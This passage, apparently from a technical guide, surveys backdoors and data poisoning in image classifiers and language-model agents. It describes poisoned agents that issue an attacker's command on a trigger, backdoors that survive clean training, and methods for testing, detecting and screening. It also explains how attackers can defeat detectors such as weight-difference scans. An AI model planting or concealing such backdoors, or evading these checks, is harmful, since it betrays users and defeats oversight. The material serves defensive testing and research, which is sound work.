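| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. After all the training, 11.5% of the poisoned agents' commands exactly matched the reference answer on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. Clean agents never issued the attacker's command, even with the trigger, and poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger.

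The attack success rate rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Three sizes are too few to predict what would happen in a model a hundred times larger, and results varied a lot between training runs. With the file path as the trigger, the 32-try success rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter agents ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

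A poisoning rate of 0.1% here means about 500,000 documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* for a simpler backdoor that made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A developer therefore can't assume that a huge training set makes a small number of poisoned documents harmless.

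But 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 in five runs, and none of the finished agents ever issued the attacker's command. A particular command is probably harder to learn than gibberish. The agents also went through three stages of clean training after the poisoning, whereas Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish directly after pretraining.

### Why clean training removes some backdoors

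Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that clean training can switch off a backdoor. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on instructions and on 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The researchers then trained the models on clean human preferences between pairs of answers, using either of two common methods. DPO learns directly from the pairs, while PPO uses a separate reward model to score new answers. Either method brought the attack success rate close to zero.

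Hu and colleagues also used DPO, with preferences from the same collection, HH-RLHF, but it hardly affected their backdoor. In the largest agents with the file-path trigger, the 32-try rate was 92.0% before DPO and 91.3% after. Model size can't easily explain the difference between the two studies' results either, because they used models of similar sizes.

One likely reason is that the preferences teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour that Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor had disabled. The preferences contain nothing about file paths or downloading programs, so DPO would have done little to change how Hu and colleagues' agents responded to the trigger. Results in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) also fit this explanation. The trigger in that paper is the length of the input, and it makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. After further training on an unrelated task,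 classifying news, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor.

The way an attacker plants a backdoor can also affect how well it lasts through later training. Hu and colleagues compared documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact with documents that showed examples of it in conversations. With the file-path trigger, the final 32-try rate for the largest agents was 92.7% for the statements and 3.2% for the examples. They suggest that later training can overwrite a habit of response without correcting a false belief. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that the training method can influence whether a backdoor survives. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, several backdoors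 worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different speeds during clean training, depending on how the poisoned examples had been distributed.

The amount of poison and the stage of training also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Retraining image classifiers has similarly mixed results. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, found that a few rounds of retraining on clean images weakened most backdoors, but one network still gave the attacker's class for almost 20% of images with a black square. Gu and colleagues retrained their US street-sign network to recognize Swedish signs. They replaced only the last layers, which kept the neurons that detected the trigger. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs, slightly better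 than one derived from a clean network, but only 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, because later poisoning can revive it. With PPO, poisoning either the fine-tuning data or the preferences alone had little effect, but poisoning both revived the backdoor in the larger models. The evidence from DPO is weaker, because poisoning the preferences alone was almost as effective as poisoning both. In one model, poisoning 1.5% of the preferences gave an attack success rate of 92.8%. Splitting the same total between the two stages, with 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preferences, gave 100%. When the researchers put a clean DPO stage before PPO, poisoned PPO preferences could no longer revive the backdoor from fine-tuning.

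Testers should measure the attack success rate on the finished model and repeat the test after any further training, because an early test can miss a backdoor that appears later. Directly after pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest models issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 30.2% of requests containing the file path. The rate rose to 92.0% after clean fine-tuning taught them the conversation format used in the test.

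### Measuring the attack success rate

For each candidate trigger, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Decide what counts as a successful attack.
2. Choose ordinary inputs from every class or type of task, leaving out those for which the attacker's answer would be correct.
3. Run each input unaltered, with the trigger, and with a harmless substitute of about the same size in the same place.
4. Run the same inputs through a reference model, if one is available.
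5. Report the attack success rate next to the clean test score and the rates for the substitute and the reference model, with the number of inputs and tries.

Researchers who plant a backdoor know what it should do, so Hu and colleagues could search each answer for the attacker's command. A tester usually has to search more broadly, such as for any command that downloads and runs an unknown program. With a classifier, the tester can check whether the trigger moves many different inputs to the same class.

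The substitute and the reference model show what the alteration does by itself. A yellow square on street signs reduced the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' clean network from 90.0% to 82.0%, perhaps because it covered part of the sign. A tester who saw only that fall might have wrongly suspected a backdoor. In the network with a backdoor meant to cause random errors, the same square reduced accuracy to 1.3%. For language models, Hu and colleagues used a neutral identifier as the substitute for the rare string.

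Per-class results matter because a backdoor may work on only one class. Suppose a trigger makes a model label 99% of trucks as deer but has no effect on the other eight non-deer classes. If the classes are the same size, the attack success rate over all nine is only 11%.

If the attack fails on all 300 suitable inputs containing the trigger, the rule of three puts its true success rate below about 1%. That limit applies only to the tested trigger and to inputs like those in the test.

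### One try or many

An image classifier normally produces the same answer every time for the same image, so testers should vary the image rather than repeat the same test. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a request that gets nine harmless answers can get a harmful one on the tenth try.

The single-try rate better measures what a user can expect from one request. The chance of at least one success in many tries matters more when an agent works unattended and a single malicious command could compromise the computer. The number of tries should then reflect how often the agent is likely to meet the trigger. The tester should use the same number for the comparison without the trigger, because false alarms also become more likely with more tries. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.06% per try and at most 1.0% over 32 tries.

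It is tempting to measure the single-try rate p and calculate the rest. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

One of Hu and colleagues' agents had a single-try rate of 3.96% with the rare string. The formula predicts a 32-try rate of 73%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The trigger evidently worked fairly often on some requests and almost never on others, so retrying those others added few successes.

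A tester who only wants to know whether a trigger works at all should try many different requests before repeating any. In a model with only 2,500 poisoned documents in its training data, the trigger worked in 0.07% of single tries, and 1.4% of requests succeeded at least once in 32 tries. A test of 100 requests with 32 tries each would have a 24% chance of finding nothing. Trying 3,200 different requests once each would reduce that chance to about 11% with the same number of runs.

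### Choosing triggers to try

Testers can start with the kinds of triggers used in published attacks. For images, these include small patches, stickers and faint patterns across the whole picture. For text, they include odd strings of characters, particular phrases, writing styles and input lengths. Testers should add anything an attacker could use to recognize a valuable target, such as company names, user names, dates and file paths. They should also consider who could put a trigger in the model's input. A stranger can place text on a web page that an agent will read, but may have no way to alter an image from a hospital's own scanner.

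A test may miss a hidden trigger even when it uses a similar one. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled the real trigger, and their models mostly behaved normally. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* repeated two of Jha and colleagues' attacks with 1,500 changed labels. The attack triggered by a wave pattern worked 99.7% of the time, almost exactly as before. The other worked only 32.4% of the time, compared with the 99.9% Jha and colleagues had reported. This may be because they had put small patches in all four corners of the image, while the repetition altered only nine pixels, the size of a single patch. Testers should therefore try triggers of several sizes and in several positions.

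Some triggers work without an exact match. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents as on those that had. If a tester thinks to check a category such as file paths, a few examples from it may be enough.

Testers can measure the attack success rate only for triggers they think to try, which is the main limit of the method. There are far too many possible triggers to try them all. A string of ten characters from an alphabet of 100, for example, can take 10^20 forms. A trigger can also look ordinary. A tester reading through a list of requests would have no reason to pick out a path with a company's name in it.

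Testing can reveal an ordinary trigger by accident. Before using an agent, a company can replay its past requests and files in an isolated environment, where a malicious command can do no harm. If the trigger is a path on the company's computers, the replay may include it even though nobody suspects it. The replay won't reveal a rare string that an attacker has not yet used. To find that, the tester would have to search the model itself for triggers that nobody has guessed.

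## Examining the trained model

A tester who can't guess the trigger can have a program search for it, but the program needs a way to tell when it has found it. This is fairly easy with an image classifier, because the attacker usually wants the model to output one of a short list of classes, and the program can try them all. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, made this approach popular.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

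Turning pictures of every kind into "deer" should take a large change to each picture. If the model has a backdoor to "deer", a few altered pixels are enough. Neural Cleanse looks for this difference, as Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues explain in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Collect clean images from all classes.
2. Pick a class t and search for a single alteration δ that makes the model assign every image to t. The search minimizes the average of loss(x + δ, t) over the images x, plus λ × Σ|δ_j|. The loss is low when the model answers t, and the second term penalizes large changes to the pixels j. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.
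3. Record the size of the alteration, Σ|δ_j|.
4. Repeat for every other class.
5. Flag the model if one class needs a far smaller alteration than the rest.

Suppose nine of ten classes need alterations of size 60 to 90, and "deer" needs one of size 9. The tester can then add the pattern reconstructed for "deer" to new images and measure its attack success rate, as with any other candidate trigger.

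The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on pictures of every class. Choudhary and colleagues note that it can miss triggers spread across the whole image. For example, the faint wave pattern that Jha and colleagues used changes many pixels slightly, so its total size may not stand out. The method may also miss a backdoor that works only on trucks, because it searches for a trigger that works on all the other classes as well. Later methods search the network's internal representation as well as the pixels, which helps them find spread-out triggers.

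### Searching language models

A language model has no short list of possible answers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues therefore argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a tester has to know what the attacker wanted. Otherwise, a search for triggers will turn up countless harmless ones, such as "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish.

Researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models and searched them for triggers, already knowing the attacker's aim, such as stopping a model from refusing harmful requests. The first search added about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, one at a time, to harmful requests. In most models the planted trigger had a high attack success rate, but so did many other tokens. The second search used gradients to assemble a string of tokens. It found general ways around the model's refusals but never the planted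 trigger. The third search measured how sharply each token disturbed the computation behind refusals, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that people can easily see something is odd about these models but have difficulty finding the trigger. A buyer may not need to find it, since noticing something odd is reason enough to look for another model. But the oddness came partly from crude fine-tuning, which also made the models easier to manipulate without the trigger, and a more careful attacker might leave fewer signs.

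In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft announced research towards a scanner for models with public weights. According to AI News, the scanner works without knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. It relies on two tendencies of poisoned models. First, they memorize some of their poisoned examples, so the trigger may appear in text they generate without a prompt. Second, triggers produce unusual patterns of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token matters.

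*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. With so few models, the true detection rate for similar backdoors could plausibly be from about 74% to 95%.

Memorization helps less in finding a backdoor when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single setting for this step, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so the full scanner might have done better.

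### Reading activations with a probe

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the model's answer. To build one, the tester collects two groups of inputs that differ in some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records their activations at one layer. The tester then subtracts one group's average activations from the other's to get a direction w. For a new input with activations h, the probe computes the score Σ w_j × h_j and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold that the tester set using separate examples.

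A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't build a probe by comparing inputs with and without it. The tester can instead build the probe's direction from general questions about the model's behavior and hope that it also separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. Even then, there may be nothing for the probe to detect unless an input contains the trigger, so a probe is more useful for monitoring the model in use than for checking it before release.

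A monitor must also raise very few false alarms. Khilar quotes results for *Watch the Weights* (2025), a monitoring method that derives its directions from changes in the weights. It flagged 56% to 100% of prompts containing a trigger, with false alarms on at most 1% of other prompts. For a service with a million requests a day, 1% would be 10,000 false alarms a day.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 language models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. They used a probe direction taken from six questions in an earlier Anthropic post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, and no single steering adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without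 breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

This experiment tested whether steering could remove the backdoor, not whether a probe could detect it. A probe detects a backdoor if triggered inputs score differently along its direction, even if that direction does not affect the model's behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with a trigger that made them continue English text in French or German, and found that some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. A probe could therefore detect the backdoor well even though steering failed.

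The result is equally compatible with a probe that detects nothing. Finding out whether the probe detects anything would require measuring its scores on inputs with and without the trigger in the same 16 models. The experiment does show that a user shouldn't count on this kind of steering to make a suspect model safe.

### Comparing the model with a trusted version

Many suppliers start from a public model and fine-tune it, so the tester can often get the original. The difference between the two sets of weights contains everything the fine-tuning changed, including any backdoor, even if the tester has no input that would activate it. Separating the backdoor from the ordinary changes is difficult. For instance, the large weights that Yang and colleagues noticed in poisoned models were hard to interpret without a baseline.

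Khilar's method names a likely trigger word without running the suspect model at all:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect. For each weight matrix in the early layers, this gives a difference ΔW.
2. For every token k in the vocabulary, run the trusted base model to get x_k, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer.
3. Compute the length of the vector ΔW × x_k. It is large if fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token.
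4. Make the same calculation for pairs of clean models fine-tuned from the same base, and find the mean and standard deviation for each token.
5. Convert the suspect's result into a standard score, z = (result − mean) / standard deviation. Rank the tokens by their highest score in any of the layers.

The fourth and fifth steps are essential because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Without those two steps, the rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

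In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In tests with rules fixed in advance, it ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of model. The models were small and had the simple task of answering questions about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The method is far from certain to work on large models. Khilar cites the conclusion of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection, that weight analysis degrades significantly on large, complex models.

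An attacker who controls training can also defeat the method. Khilar simulated one who left the first 13 layers untrained, planted the backdoor above them and filled the untrained layers with noise of a normal size. The method failed on all eight such models, and the backdoors still worked every time. Another simulated attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, which also defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data can't do either of these things.

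Identifying the trigger doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

The comparison also depends on the trusted version being clean. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoors during pretraining. If a tester subtracted such a pretrained model from its fine-tuned version, much of the backdoor would cancel out. The trusted version has to come from before the poisoning or from a different source.

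Testers can compare behaviour and activations as well as weights. Two models may give the same answers to every ordinary question but have different activations on inputs that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked the 512 generated texts by a score based on such differences. The only text about Harry Potter came second, although it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The first and third texts were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have to read the top of the list and recognize the clue.

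*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. It reports that this comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviour, including backdoors. The auditor can look up which texts activate a changed neuron most strongly, and so get a description of the change instead of a single suspicious word.

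### Testing with small random noise

Some poisoning makes the model fragile without planting a trigger. *Deferred Poisoning*, by He, Tian and colleagues, presents an attack on image classifiers that is meant to leave training and validation accuracy normal. The damage appears later, when fog, a poor camera or an adversary slightly alters the images.

The attack works through the curvature of the loss. A classifier's loss on an image is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right class. The loss around an image can be pictured as a bowl, with the unaltered image at the bottom. A small change to the image raises the loss steeply if the bowl is narrow, but hardly at all if it is wide. An ordinary test measures only the loss at the bottom, which can be equally low in both cases.

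For a change of size h in one direction, the loss near the bottom is approximately

loss(x + h) = loss(x) + ½ × c × h²,

where c is the curvature. Suppose the loss on the unaltered image is 0.1, which means that the model gives the right class a probability of about 90%. With h = 0.1 and a curvature of 2, the loss rises to 0.11 and the probability stays at about 90%. With a curvature of 200, the loss rises to 1.1 and the probability falls to 33%.

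To create such narrow bowls, the attacker alternates between training a model on both the original images and slightly altered copies, and adjusting the alterations so that the model still classifies the copies correctly but the curvature around them increases. The attacker then releases the altered images with their correct labels. In the main experiments, no pixel changed by more than 3 of the 255 brightness levels. The alterations also worked on types of network that the attacker hadn't used to make them. The attack assumes access to the whole training set, far more than most of the attackers described so far would have.

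He and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the test images of CIFAR-10 and compared networks trained on clean and poisoned data:

| Network | Clean training, no noise | Poisoned training, no noise | Clean training, with noise | Poisoned training, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 80% | 45% |
| ResNet18 | 81% | 76% | 60% | 41% |
| ResNet50 | 78% | 73% | 63% | 37% |

Noise lowered the clean networks' scores by 9 to 21 percentage points and the poisoned networks' scores by 30 to 36. But the poisoned networks already scored 5 to 14 points lower without noise, so the attack was less well hidden here than He and colleagues suggest. Developers with a clean network for comparison would have noticed the drop in VGG16.

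On TinyImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the attack was much better hidden, with accuracy falling by at most one point in three networks. He and colleagues measured fragility with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters a network's answer. For ResNet18, this change shrank from 0.28% of the image's size to 0.09%, but with PGD, another search method, it shrank only from 0.50% to 0.42%. They tested random noise only on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show that a model with normal accuracy can collapse under such noise.

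A tester can check for this fragility without knowing anything about the attack. The tester first chooses disturbances that will occur in use, such as camera noise, compression or changes in brightness, and sets each at several strengths. The tester then runs the same test images with and without the disturbances, repeating the runs several times for random disturbances, and records both the accuracy and the share of answers that change. Plotting accuracy against the strength of each disturbance shows whether accuracy falls gradually or sharply.

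The result has to be compared with a reference model's, because clean networks can be fragile too. In the table, clean ResNet18 lost 21 points, more than twice as much as clean VGG16. Even a collapse in performance doesn't prove poisoning, but a model that fails under the disturbances expected in use is unsuitable for that use whatever the cause.

Random noise is a poor way to find a backdoor because it will almost never resemble the trigger. He et al. trained VGG16 with five kinds of backdoor and found that DeepFool had to change inputs by 0.64% to 1.01% to alter the network's classifications. The required change was 1.19% for the clean network and 0.32% for the network with deferred poisoning.

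If developers suspect deferred poisoning, they can retrain the model with a penalty on curvature. In ResNet18, this increased the change DeepFool needed to cause a misclassification from 0.39% to 1.54%, more than the clean network's 1.24%. It also reduced accuracy from 76% to 71%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings no efficient test can find every backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The result depends on how much of the model the tester can see.

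With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model checks whether part of each application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it gives the same output as a model without the check.

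Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one application on which the two models differ. This works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester who can read the weights (white-box access) may discover the signature check but still can't produce an input that activates it.

The second result applies even when testers can read everything, including the training data, but only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure exactly, except for hiding a pattern in the random numbers. Adding a secret key to any input then flips the model's answer. To find the pattern, a tester would have to solve either certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or sparse PCA (detecting a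 faint signal confined to a few unknown coordinates). If somebody found efficient solutions to these problems, the guarantees would no longer hold.

Even if the assumptions are correct, the lattice-based version has a practical weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's. The attacker therefore gains no special power from the backdoor, even though it is undetectable.

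Three papers from 2026 have brought the white-box result closer to the networks people use. One is *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026).

| Work | Networks covered | What the attacker changes | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random features | The random numbers used in training | Proved, if lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
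| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the other layers | The random numbers for the first layer | Proved even against testers with unlimited computing power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | The finished weights | Proved relative to a noisy copy of the clean model, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, both image classifiers | The finished weights | Conjectured |

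Bogdanov and colleagues give the strongest guarantee, but for a different kind of backdoor. It lets its owner change an input a great deal while hardly changing the output, which could, for example, hide an item that a detector should flag.

Choudhary and colleagues tested their attack against Neural Cleanse and two of its successors. On average, the three did little better than guessing, with an advantage of 0.12 where guessing scores 0. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model to which the attacker has added noise. The proof therefore doesn't cover a tester who has the original weights and can see that someone has changed them.

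### What someone who only poisons data can hide

In every row of the table, the attacker controls either the training process or the finished weights. A dishonest supplier has that control, but somebody who plants web pages in a public collection or bribes an annotator does not. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors from data poisoning would probably be detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave a recognizable pattern in the model's activations. The later papers have brought the theory closer to real networks, but they haven't extended the guarantee of undetectability to attackers who can change only the data.

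Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, addresses these weaker attackers. Suppose the attacker uses a secret rule for deciding which inputs count as triggered to label m training examples, and ordinary training then produces a model that follows the rule. A defender with m examples labelled by the same rule could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it, so an attacker who has only labels to work with can't build the equivalent of a digital signature.

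To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models on sequences of 16 numbers, using 10,000 triggered examples. When the secret rule depended on one position in the sequence, the attacker's models were right on about 86% to 94% of new sequences, and the defender's on about 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither group did better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples but hadn't learned a backdoor that worked on new ones.

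The argument doesn't cover attackers who also tailor the training inputs to their secret, as some clean-label attacks do. It also assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which a tester who doesn't know the trigger lacks. Kaneko tried to find such examples by using an existing search method on backdoors that required several phrases to be present at once. The search found good enough examples for up to eight phrases but usually failed at ten. The result therefore rules out a cryptographic barrier to reconstructing the rule, but it doesn't rule out the ordinary difficulty of finding a rare string for the first time. Kaneko leaves open the separate question of whether poisoned data alone could plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects.

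A buyer who can't rule out a dishonest supplier can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training is unreliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that ordinary training steps leave it unchanged. They suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This neutralizes triggers that are much smaller than the noise, but it lowers accuracy somewhat, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

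A buyer can also require a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or the buyer must supply them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and the proof helps only a buyer who knows which program and data to ask for.

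## Screening the training data and limiting its influence

A developer who has the training data can look for poison there instead of in the finished model, and a buyer can ask the supplier to do so. Nobody can read millions of examples, so researchers have written programs that pick out suspicious ones. Each program relies on some difference between poisoned and ordinary examples, and misses poisoned examples that lack that difference. Developers can also train the model so that no small set of examples has much influence, which doesn't require removing the poison.

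### Removing examples with high loss

If an attacker attaches wrong answers to a few examples, a model trained mostly on clean data should give those answers a low probability and so have a high loss on them.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested this idea. Their poisoned examples taught a language model to treat any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive, including insults and bad reviews. With 100 such examples in a training set of about 5,000, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name. Its accuracy on ordinary texts was unaffected. The filter works as follows:

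1. Train the model on all the data for two epochs, which are complete passes through the data.
2. Compute the loss on every training example.
3. Remove the examples with the highest loss.
4. Train a new model on the rest.

Removing the worst 6.3% of the examples eliminated half of the poisoned examples, but only about one in six of those removed was poisoned. After retraining, the misclassification rate was 35.2% and validation accuracy was 3.0% lower.

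The result depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss. After six epochs, the model had learned the poisoned answers too, and removing half of the poison would have required deleting 53.2% of the data, slightly more than if examples were deleted at random. Using the loss from before fine-tuning, it would have required deleting 22.4%. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't check when it is best to measure the loss.

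Some poison never has a high loss. In *BackdoorBench*, image classifiers usually fitted the poisoned examples faster than the clean ones, so a filter that removes high-loss examples would tend to remove clean images. Clean-label poison may also have a low loss, because its labels are correct. After a subpopulation attack, the filter can make the damage worse, as TRIM, a similar defence, did in tests by Jagielski and colleagues.

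### Comparing a label with those of similar examples

Confident learning compares each label with a model's prediction. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, compare it with the labels of similar examples instead:

1. Run every training example through a network and record the activations of its second-to-last layer.
2. For each example, find the k others with the most similar activations.
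3. Remove the example if its label is not the most common one among those neighbours.

They designed the check for attacks that alter a few correctly labelled pictures of frogs so that a network represents them much like one particular picture of a plane. The altered frogs then lie among planes, and the mismatch between their labels and their neighbours' reveals them. If there are n poisoned images and k is greater than 2n, the poison can't form a majority of any image's k nearest neighbours. The developer therefore doesn't need to know n exactly, as long as k is large enough.

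With k = 5,000, the check removed 799 of 800 poisoned images, in 16 separate sets of 50, along with 0.6% of the clean images. It stopped all the attacks, every one of which had worked without it. A simpler filter, which removed the 1% of images farthest from their class average, found only 395 of the 800. However, the network that supplied the activations in this test was trained only on clean data, which isn't possible for a developer who has only the suspect data.

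The check relies on clean labels outnumbering poisoned ones among similar examples. A subpopulation attack can add as many mislabelled copies as a group has genuine members, which brings the vote close to a tie. If annotators have mislabelled every invoice of one type, the neighbours all have the same wrong label. The check can also remove clean examples of a rare class, because neighbours from other classes may outvote a class with far fewer than k members.

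### Clustering activations within a class

A network with a backdoor may classify both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but it gets there from different features of the image. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example.
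2. Separate the examples by class.
3. Within each class, compress the activations to about ten numbers per example and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to form two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters even in a clean class. The most reliable test was to train a new network without one of the clusters and use it to classify the excluded examples. If it assigns most of them to another class, their labels are probably wrong. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually contained about 15% and 85% of the examples, whereas clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30.

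On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the network's activations sorted almost every example correctly, whereas clustering the raw pixels was right only 58.6% of the time. On film reviews, one cluster contained 479 reviews labeled negative, and its most prominent word was the signature the attacker had used as a trigger. A developer who read a few of these reviews would have found both the poison and the trigger.

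These experiments poisoned between 10% and 33% of a class. If the share were 0.1%, k-means would probably split the ordinary examples in two and leave the poison inside one of the halves. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images also don't separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that, for backdoors in networks nobody has poisoned, sets of images with the trigger formed no clearer clusters than sets without it.

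### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also search for a hidden minority within each class, but they rank the examples instead of splitting them in two:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and take the representation r_i of each example i in a class, which is its list of activations at a late layer.
2. Subtract the class average r̄ from each representation.
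3. Find the top singular vector v of the resulting table, which is the direction along which the representations vary most.
4. Give each example the outlier score ((r_i − r̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and retrain.

The method works if the poison itself causes much of the variation. Suppose that a share ε of a class is poisoned, that the average poisoned and average clean representations are a distance d apart, and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The gap between the groups then adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line that joins their averages. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups almost completely if

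d² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

The condition requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 77σ apart with 0.1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with smaller gaps, though rare poison has to be much more distinctive.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 in one CIFAR-10 class. One round of removal usually left fewer than ten of them. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. Applied to all ten classes as written, the algorithm would remove 3,750 images to catch 250. A developer with plenty of data can apparently tolerate losing many clean images this way.

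*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that backdoors in models of computer code had a 100% attack success rate when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

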